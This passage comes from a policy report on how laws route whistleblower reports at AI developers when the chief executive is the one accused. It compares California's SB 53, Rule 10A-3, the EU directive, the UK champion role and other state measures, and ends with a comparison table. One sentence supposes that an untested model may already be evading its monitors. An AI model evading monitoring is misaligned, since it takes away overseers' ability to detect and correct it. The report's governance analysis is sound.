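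Richter and Kusner tested the method only in simulations, and they assume that the auditor can be trusted with the reports. They warn that it does not protect against leaked access logs, audits with too narrow a scope, or retaliation based on other information. The chief executive has plenty of such information, including memories of who objected. The method's targets can be teams, product lines or safety processes as well as whole companies, so one developer could use the idea internally.

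### Routine audits of executive decisions

The board may not need randomness to check something as simple as whether a required test took place. Every quarter, an outside auditor could compare the list of models in wide internal use with the test results. In the fictional case, the auditor would find that the test was missing whether or not the evaluator had reported it, and the board could truthfully cite the audit as its reason for investigating further. The chief executive would learn almost nothing about the evaluator from a routine quarterly audit. But the executive might falsify the records or leave the model off the list, so a confidential report would still help the auditor know where to look.

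Copying executives' messages and interviewing their staff is too expensive and intrusive to do for every decision. The board could instead audit a few important decisions this way each quarter, chosen at random, and add any decision that a report had questioned. The auditors would need to begin every audit with the same questions. If they normally looked only at budgets but asked about a safety test in one audit, the chief executive could easily tell that a report had prompted it.

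The board should announce the audit system in advance, as VoxDev's summary recommends for garbled surveys, and refuse to say why it chose to audit a particular decision. Calling an audit random when a report prompted it would be a lie, and Delaware judges have treated directors who deceive a colleague much more harshly than those who stay silent.

The theory's advice to leave some reports uninvestigated is harder to follow. If the board drew lots and ignored the evaluator's report, the untested model would stay in use, and the company would have to tell the evaluator in the monthly update required by SB 53 that nothing was happening. Shareholders can also sue directors who knowingly ignore a serious warning that the company is breaking the law. The board could more easily vary the timing, for example by holding a non-urgent report until the next scheduled batch of audits, which would hide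 the date of the report and still guarantee an inquiry.

Routine audits give poor cover in three situations. The first is when very few people could have reported. Even if there is only a one-third chance that a report prompted the audit, a sole possible reporter faces that entire probability of being the source. With two possible reporters, each faces 17% on average. If the chief executive knows of their own wrongdoing and the probability of a report is 82%, a sole possible reporter faces 82%, and each of two faces 41% on average.

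An investigation into a unique event is also hard to disguise. A board can plausibly audit one internal launch among twenty, but it has no routine reason to ask what the chief executive said to a particular investor over dinner. If the untested model may already be evading its monitors, the directors have to act at once instead of waiting for the next batch of audits, and the chief executive will probably guess why.

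Most executives the auditors examine will have done nothing wrong. They lose working time, strangers read their messages, and colleagues may assume that an audit means guilt. The board can reduce this burden by starting every audit with documents and using messages and interviews only if something is missing. But the auditors would then have to follow the same sequence after a report, which gives the chief executive some warning before anyone copies the messages. If the danger to the evidence is serious, the investigator should secretly copy the messages first, even though the chief executive may later find out and conclude that somebody reported.

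## Rules that name an independent recipient

SB 53 requires a company to share reports with all its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Some other laws instead name a recipient whom the chief executive should not control, such as a committee of independent directors or a public authority. Nobody then has to decide whether a report accuses an executive. An evaluator's report that "the company" skipped a test goes to the same recipient as one that names the chief executive. But few people inside a company are free of its chief executive's influence, and a public authority can do little without contacting the company.

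### Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit committee

Congress wrote the best-known American rule of this kind after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. That August, Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, had warned Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, about the accounting for partnerships that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran. Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had advised on some of the deals, handled the inquiry and recommended no wider investigation. Watkins later told Congress that Fastow had found out about her warning, tried to have her fired and taken her laptop.

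Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a board committee responsible for the complaint procedure. According to Mondaq's *SEC adopts new rule on listing standards for audit committees*, it added section 10A(m)(1) to the Securities Exchange Act and directed the SEC to write a rule. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* put the requirement into effect through the stock exchanges. An exchange may not list a company that fails to comply, though it must first give the company a chance to correct the problem.

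Rule 10A-3, published in the eCFR as *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, requires each member of the audit committee to be a director who takes no fees from the company except for board work and who is not an "affiliated person", such as someone who controls the company. A chief executive draws a salary and so does not qualify as independent. The committee must set up procedures for handling complaints about "accounting, internal accounting controls, or auditing matters", including a confidential, anonymous way for employees to raise concerns. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate to pay them.

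SB 53 gives independent directors no such budget. A director who received the evaluator's report might need an executive's approval to hire an outside law firm, while an audit committee could hire one without waiting for approval.

The evaluator could not count on any of this, because a skipped safety test is not normally an accounting matter. But Rule 10A-3 does not stop an audit committee from accepting safety complaints too. This would cost a listed AI developer little, since the committee, funding and complaint procedure already exist. The members might know little about testing models, but they could hire people who do.

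Even for accounting complaints, the rule requires the audit committee to establish a procedure but not to open the complaints itself. The SEC left the details to each company, so a committee can let the compliance department read every complaint and send the committee a quarterly summary. A complaint about the chief executive then goes first to a case manager who works for the chief executive.

The independence test for audit committee members mainly concerns money and control. It counts fees that the company pays to a director's spouse or minor children, and Nasdaq's own listing rules exclude close relatives of executives. Neither the test nor Nasdaq's rules exclude an old friend whom the chief executive recruited to the board. Audit committees normally report to the full board, so members have to decide what to leave out when the accused is present. A chief executive who notices the committee's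 lawyers asking about a transaction can still work out who probably complained.

### Which AI developers the rule covers

Rule 10A-3 applies to the developers already listed: Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The rule requires an anonymous route for employees "of the listed issuer". Read literally, this might exclude employees of a subsidiary such as xAI, but large groups usually run one hotline for everybody.

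The rule does not yet apply to OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that the company filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June, but the duty begins only when a company lists. In September, Altman ruled out going public in 2026, according to Berkowitz and Phifer's *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (2026). He said OpenAI had a lot of safety work to do and was happy to do it as a private company. While OpenAI stays private, federal law does not require its independent directors to run a complaint procedure.

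Newly listed companies can comply in stages. Only one audit committee member has to be independent for the first 90 days after the registration statement takes effect, and a majority must be for the rest of the first year. Anthropic listed in November, so its committee could have only one independent member until about mid-February 2027. A company that uses this allowance must disclose this and assess whether it harms the committee's ability to act independently.

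SpaceX and Anthropic are both "controlled companies", Nasdaq's term for companies in which one person or group holds most of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some governance rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. Rule 10A-3 has no such exemption, so both companies still need an independent audit committee. But Elon Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and board chair, and according to the company's registration statement, his shares let him control the election of the entire board. The directors who would investigate a complaint about Musk therefore depend on his votes for their seats, which does not count against their independence under the rule.

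Anthropic's position is better, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. However, Anthropic has also created a class of shares, with votes on only a few matters, for employees other than its co-founders. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, directors the Trust elected are fairly safe from a chief executive acting alone, but less safe from one backed by the other founders and the staff. Most of OpenAI's staff backed Altman in November 2023.

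### The European Union's impartial person

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, covers far more subjects than accounting, including product safety, public health and data protection. Member states had to write it into national law. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel and designate "an impartial person or department" to follow up on reports. The channel must keep the reporter's identity confidential and keep out "non-authorised staff members". The company has seven days to acknowledge a report and a further three months to tell the reporter how it is responding. An outside vendor that runs the channel must meet the same standards.

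The directive contains no exception that names the accused, so any duty to withhold a report from the chief executive must come from these general words. They are stronger than the word "reasonable" in SB 53. A chief executive can hardly be impartial about a report on their own conduct, and a company that leaves them off the list of authorised staff must not let them see who made the report. That duty covers the reporter's identity but not necessarily the accusation, so the company could tell the chief executive that somebody had reported the skipped test, provided that the details did not point to the evaluator.

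The operative articles do not define "impartial". A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the directive, states that the role should ensure independence and the absence of conflicts of interest. It suggests that a smaller organisation could give the role to a compliance officer or lawyer who is well placed to report directly to its head. This arrangement works for almost every report, but not for one about the head of the organisation. The directive does not name a substitute for that case, so the company or national law has to supply one.

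The directive lets people avoid the problem by reporting straight to a public authority. Member states must encourage people to report internally first only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. An employee accusing the chief executive could reasonably doubt that the company would deal with the breach effectively, and could reasonably fear retaliation. The directive also protects contractors, shareholders, board members and job applicants, as well as the reporter's colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not cover family members, although both partners in San Francisco Bay Area couples often work in AI.

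California's act is better on anonymity than the directive, which leaves each member state to decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. The directive does protect an anonymous reporter who is later identified.

From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports that a company has broken the Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. An evaluator in a European office could use either route, but skipping the test might not count as a violation of the Act. The Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. According to one of its recitals, these duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that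 uses an untested model internally could therefore violate SB 53 without violating the AI Act.

### Britain's whistleblowers' champion

Since 2016, British financial regulators have required large banks, insurers and investment firms to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion", who must be a non-executive director if the firm has one. The champion oversees the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's whistleblowing arrangements, including those that protect whistleblowers from reprisals. The firm must give the champion enough authority, information and resources to do this, including access to independent legal advice. At least once a year, the board receives a report on how the arrangements are working.

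The champion does not have to handle individual reports, which weakens the scheme when the accused is the chief executive. Barclays had to appoint a champion by March 2016, although the remaining rules did not take effect until September. Jes Staley began looking for the author of the anonymous letter that June, and the board did not hear of the search for months. A champion who doesn't handle reports depends on employees to say that something has gone wrong. The chief executive may also have had a say in choosing the champion, as with any director.

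These rules do not cover AI developers, but a developer could name an independent recipient without a new law. This would work better for the evaluator if reports about executives went to the champion unopened.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

The newer American measures on AI add little for an employee who accuses a chief executive. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers (November 2026). The act requires safety frameworks and incident reports, much as SB 53 does, but it does not require an internal reporting channel, so it has no rule that keeps reports from the people they accuse. Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law is broader than California's in some ways, and LawAI notes that it covers contractors and reports of dangers to public health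 and safety even when no law has been broken.

New York generally expects employees to try in good faith to notify the employer before they go to a public body. It makes an exception if the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor already knows of the problem and will not correct it, or that notifying the employer would lead to evidence being destroyed. An evaluator whose chief executive had ordered the breach could probably rely on both grounds.

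Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who compares the safety framework with the testing records could find the missing test without anyone reporting it, though perhaps a year late. It is unconfirmed whether SB 315 also requires an internal channel, and whether any such channel withholds reports from the people they accuse. If the drafters copied SB 53's wording, the law has the same gaps. Since 2025, Illinois's general whistleblower law has protected employees who take a concern to a board member, so an evaluator there could write directly to an independent director.

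The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would forbid retaliation against employees and contractors who report dangers or violations involving AI to the government or inside the company. As introduced, it neither requires companies to run a reporting channel nor limits who may see a report. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if it became law, it would help the evaluator only after the chief executive had retaliated.

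### Reporting to the Attorney General

An evaluator in California can report to the government without first reporting to the company. SB 53 protects a covered employee who gives information to the Attorney General or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act, as published on FindLaw, also bars the company from using a policy or contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to prevent such a report. Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing hotline for whistleblowers in every industry. Federal trade-secret law also gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law.

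The hotline statute, section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, requires the state to keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential only during the initial review of the call. SB 53 allows the Attorney General to pass covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It also exempts these reports from California's public-records law, so the chief executive cannot get one through a records request. But if the state sues and needs the evaluator as a witness, the company will probably learn who they are. The evaluator could withhold their name from the start.

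As LawAI explains, the Attorney General refers hotline calls to the appropriate authority for "review and possible investigation". When a developer has broken its own safety framework, that authority is the Attorney General, who can subpoena documents and testimony and sue for penalties under SB 53. The Attorney General might also be able to seek a court order against the continuing breach under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices generally, though nobody seems to have tested this with SB 53.

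LawAI finds that if the danger breaks no law, the office has no clear mandate to intervene, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. LawAI also thinks the office needs access to specialised expertise to judge them. The evaluator has no right to make the state investigate or to be told what it decides, whereas SB 53 entitles a person who uses the internal channel to monthly updates.

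This route deals with two of the three conditions that can defeat an exception for the accused. The chief executive's seat on the board gives no access to the state's files, and the people who open the report do not work for the chief executive. The third condition remains, because a subpoena for one test result on one model would lead the chief executive to think that somebody had probably talked and to suspect the same twelve people. Investigators could instead ask for the test results of every recent model, which would take them longer but reveal less.

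Another drawback of reporting only to the state is that the six other directors, who can stop the use of the model much faster than a lawsuit can, may not find out for months. An evaluator who trusts some of them could report to those directors as well as the state. If the evaluator expects the chief executive to destroy evidence, it makes sense to contact the Attorney General first, so that the state has an account of the facts before anyone at the company hears of the report.

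### The case for SB 53's simpler rule

SB 53's method costs little and is easy to apply correctly in ordinary cases, because a company does not have to create a committee, recruit directors or argue about who is independent. The rule applies to private companies like OpenAI as well as listed ones, and it covers the dangers an AI evaluator is likely to know about. LawAI regards the quarterly sharing as the most important feature of the internal channel, because it gives the board an overview of employees' concerns and a way to check on the channel itself.

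Wide sharing also makes a report harder to suppress. Suppose the evaluator's report goes to six directors and four officers, and each independently has a 20% chance of insisting that the company act on it. The chance that at least one does so is 89%, compared with 49% for a committee of three. But if each recipient also has a 10% chance of telling the chief executive, the chance of a leak is 65% with ten recipients and 27% with three.

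The percentages are invented, and real recipients influence one another. The four officers work for the chief executive, so they are probably less likely than the directors to insist on action and more likely to talk about the report. The example still shows why the better method depends on the report. If an engineer has found a danger that no leader knows about, the company should want as many capable people as possible to hear of it, including an officer with the technical knowledge to understand it at once. If the report is about something the chief executive did deliberately, each extra reader adds more risk and less benefit.

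A company can combine the two methods without breaking SB 53. It could send a report about an executive to a few independent directors on the day it arrives, and share it with the remaining officers and directors at the end of the quarter. By then an investigator would usually have copied the evidence. This would not help the evaluator if the chief executive had chosen those directors for their loyalty. The general counsel would also still see the full report within three months.

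### The rules compared

The table shows how each rule applies to the evaluator's report about the skipped test. Its last three columns cover the conditions that can defeat an exception for the accused.

| Rule | Recipient | Does it cover the skipped test? | The accused sits on the board | The accused has power over the staff | The accused can infer the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's internal channel | All officers and directors, but the company may leave out the accused | Yes | The company need not send the accused the report, but may | No safeguard | Anonymous reporting, but no explicit ban on searching for the reporter |
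| Rule 10A-3 | Whoever the audit committee's procedure names | Normally no, because it covers only accounting and auditing | The accused is not independent, but may influence who joins the committee | The committee can hire its own advisers, but may rely on company staff | Anonymous reporting only |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | An impartial person or department | Only if skipping it breaks EU law, such as the AI Act | No specific rule | The person must be impartial, but may report to the accused | Identity is confidential; member states decide on anonymous reports |
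| UK whistleblowers' champion | Company staff, whom a non-executive director oversees | No, because it covers only financial firms | The champion is normally not an executive, but the accused may influence the choice | The champion has resources, but need not see reports | Regulators can fine an executive who searches for the reporter, as they did Staley |
| New York's RAISE Act | No internal channel | Not applicable | No rule | No rule | No rule |
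| Illinois's SB 315 | Internal channel unconfirmed | An annual audit may find the missing test from 2028 | Unconfirmed | The auditor must be independent | An annual audit need not imply that anyone reported |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | No required internal channel | It would protect some reports from retaliation | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| California's Attorney General | A state office | Yes | The accused has no access as a director | The staff work for the state | Confidential during the initial review; questions to the company may reveal the report |
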